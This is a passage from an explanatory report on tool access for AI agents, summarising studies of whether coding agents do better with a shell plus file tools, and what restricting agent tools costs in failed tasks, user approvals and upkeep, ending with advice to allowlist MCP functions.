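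Tools made for specific tasks can still be worth keeping alongside a shell. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 65 software faults, with ten attempts at each under six tool arrangements. Each model fixed a similar share of the faults under every arrangement, but all three were more consistent when they had simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files as well as the shell. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, adding these tools raised the estimated chance of fixing a fault nine times in a row from 2.0% to 9.4%. An owner who removes such tools because the shell can do the same work might not notice the loss after a single test run.

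Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, also found that the benefit depends on the model. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, as well as Mistral-Medium-3.5, on software faults and command-line tasks, giving each model either a shell alone or eight tools including a shell. The larger set helped models that used a shell poorly, while models that used it well cost less to run with the shell alone. The file tools also ran automatic checks after edits, so Fan and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to the number of tools.

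All three studies tested agents on demanding, varied work. Their results are a good reason to give a shell to an agent that fixes software, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent that answers questions about employee leave should have one.

### Which losses have researchers measured?

Failed requests are the best-measured loss. AgentDojo's tool filter reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.3 percentage points overall. Completion fell by 14.6 points on Slack tasks and 11 on office tasks, but rose by 4 points on travel tasks. A likely reason for the losses is that an agent sometimes discovers which tool it needs only partway through a task, after the filter has hidden it. Enforcing Noyan's first set of ceilings would also have caused failures, because up to 46 of the 600 tasks (7.7%) would have lacked a permission they needed.

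These losses come from removing tools that some tasks needed. Removing a function that fails the plausible-link test should cause few failures on tasks within the agent's purpose, as long as the owner's list of requests is complete.

*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers who build agents, found that reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy and tool use that made their products agents. That is a real loss for a general assistant, but not for an agent that handles leave requests and doesn't need to edit calendars.

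Removing tools can also lead to workarounds. An employee whose agent can no longer send email may copy its answer into an unapproved AI tool, or a developer may add a shell to restore one missing function. Neither the studies of per-task grants nor the shell comparisons measured this. Zhu and colleagues estimated that users would have to approve something in 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user, but the users were simulated. Simulated users can't show whether real people would read the approval prompts or click through them.

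Keeping tool restrictions up to date also takes work. MiniScope needs a current record of what every scope allows in every connected service, AgenTRIM needs a risk label for each tool, and Noyan's design needs a ceiling for each role and a list of bans. Zhu and colleagues and Betser and colleagues report the extra running time and computing cost, but not the hours staff would spend on these records.

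Deleting a tool usually takes the least upkeep, but a deleted function can return if the agent automatically accepts whatever an MCP server offers. The developer can prevent this by listing the functions the agent may use instead of the ones it may not. A new function then stays off until somebody adds it to the list.
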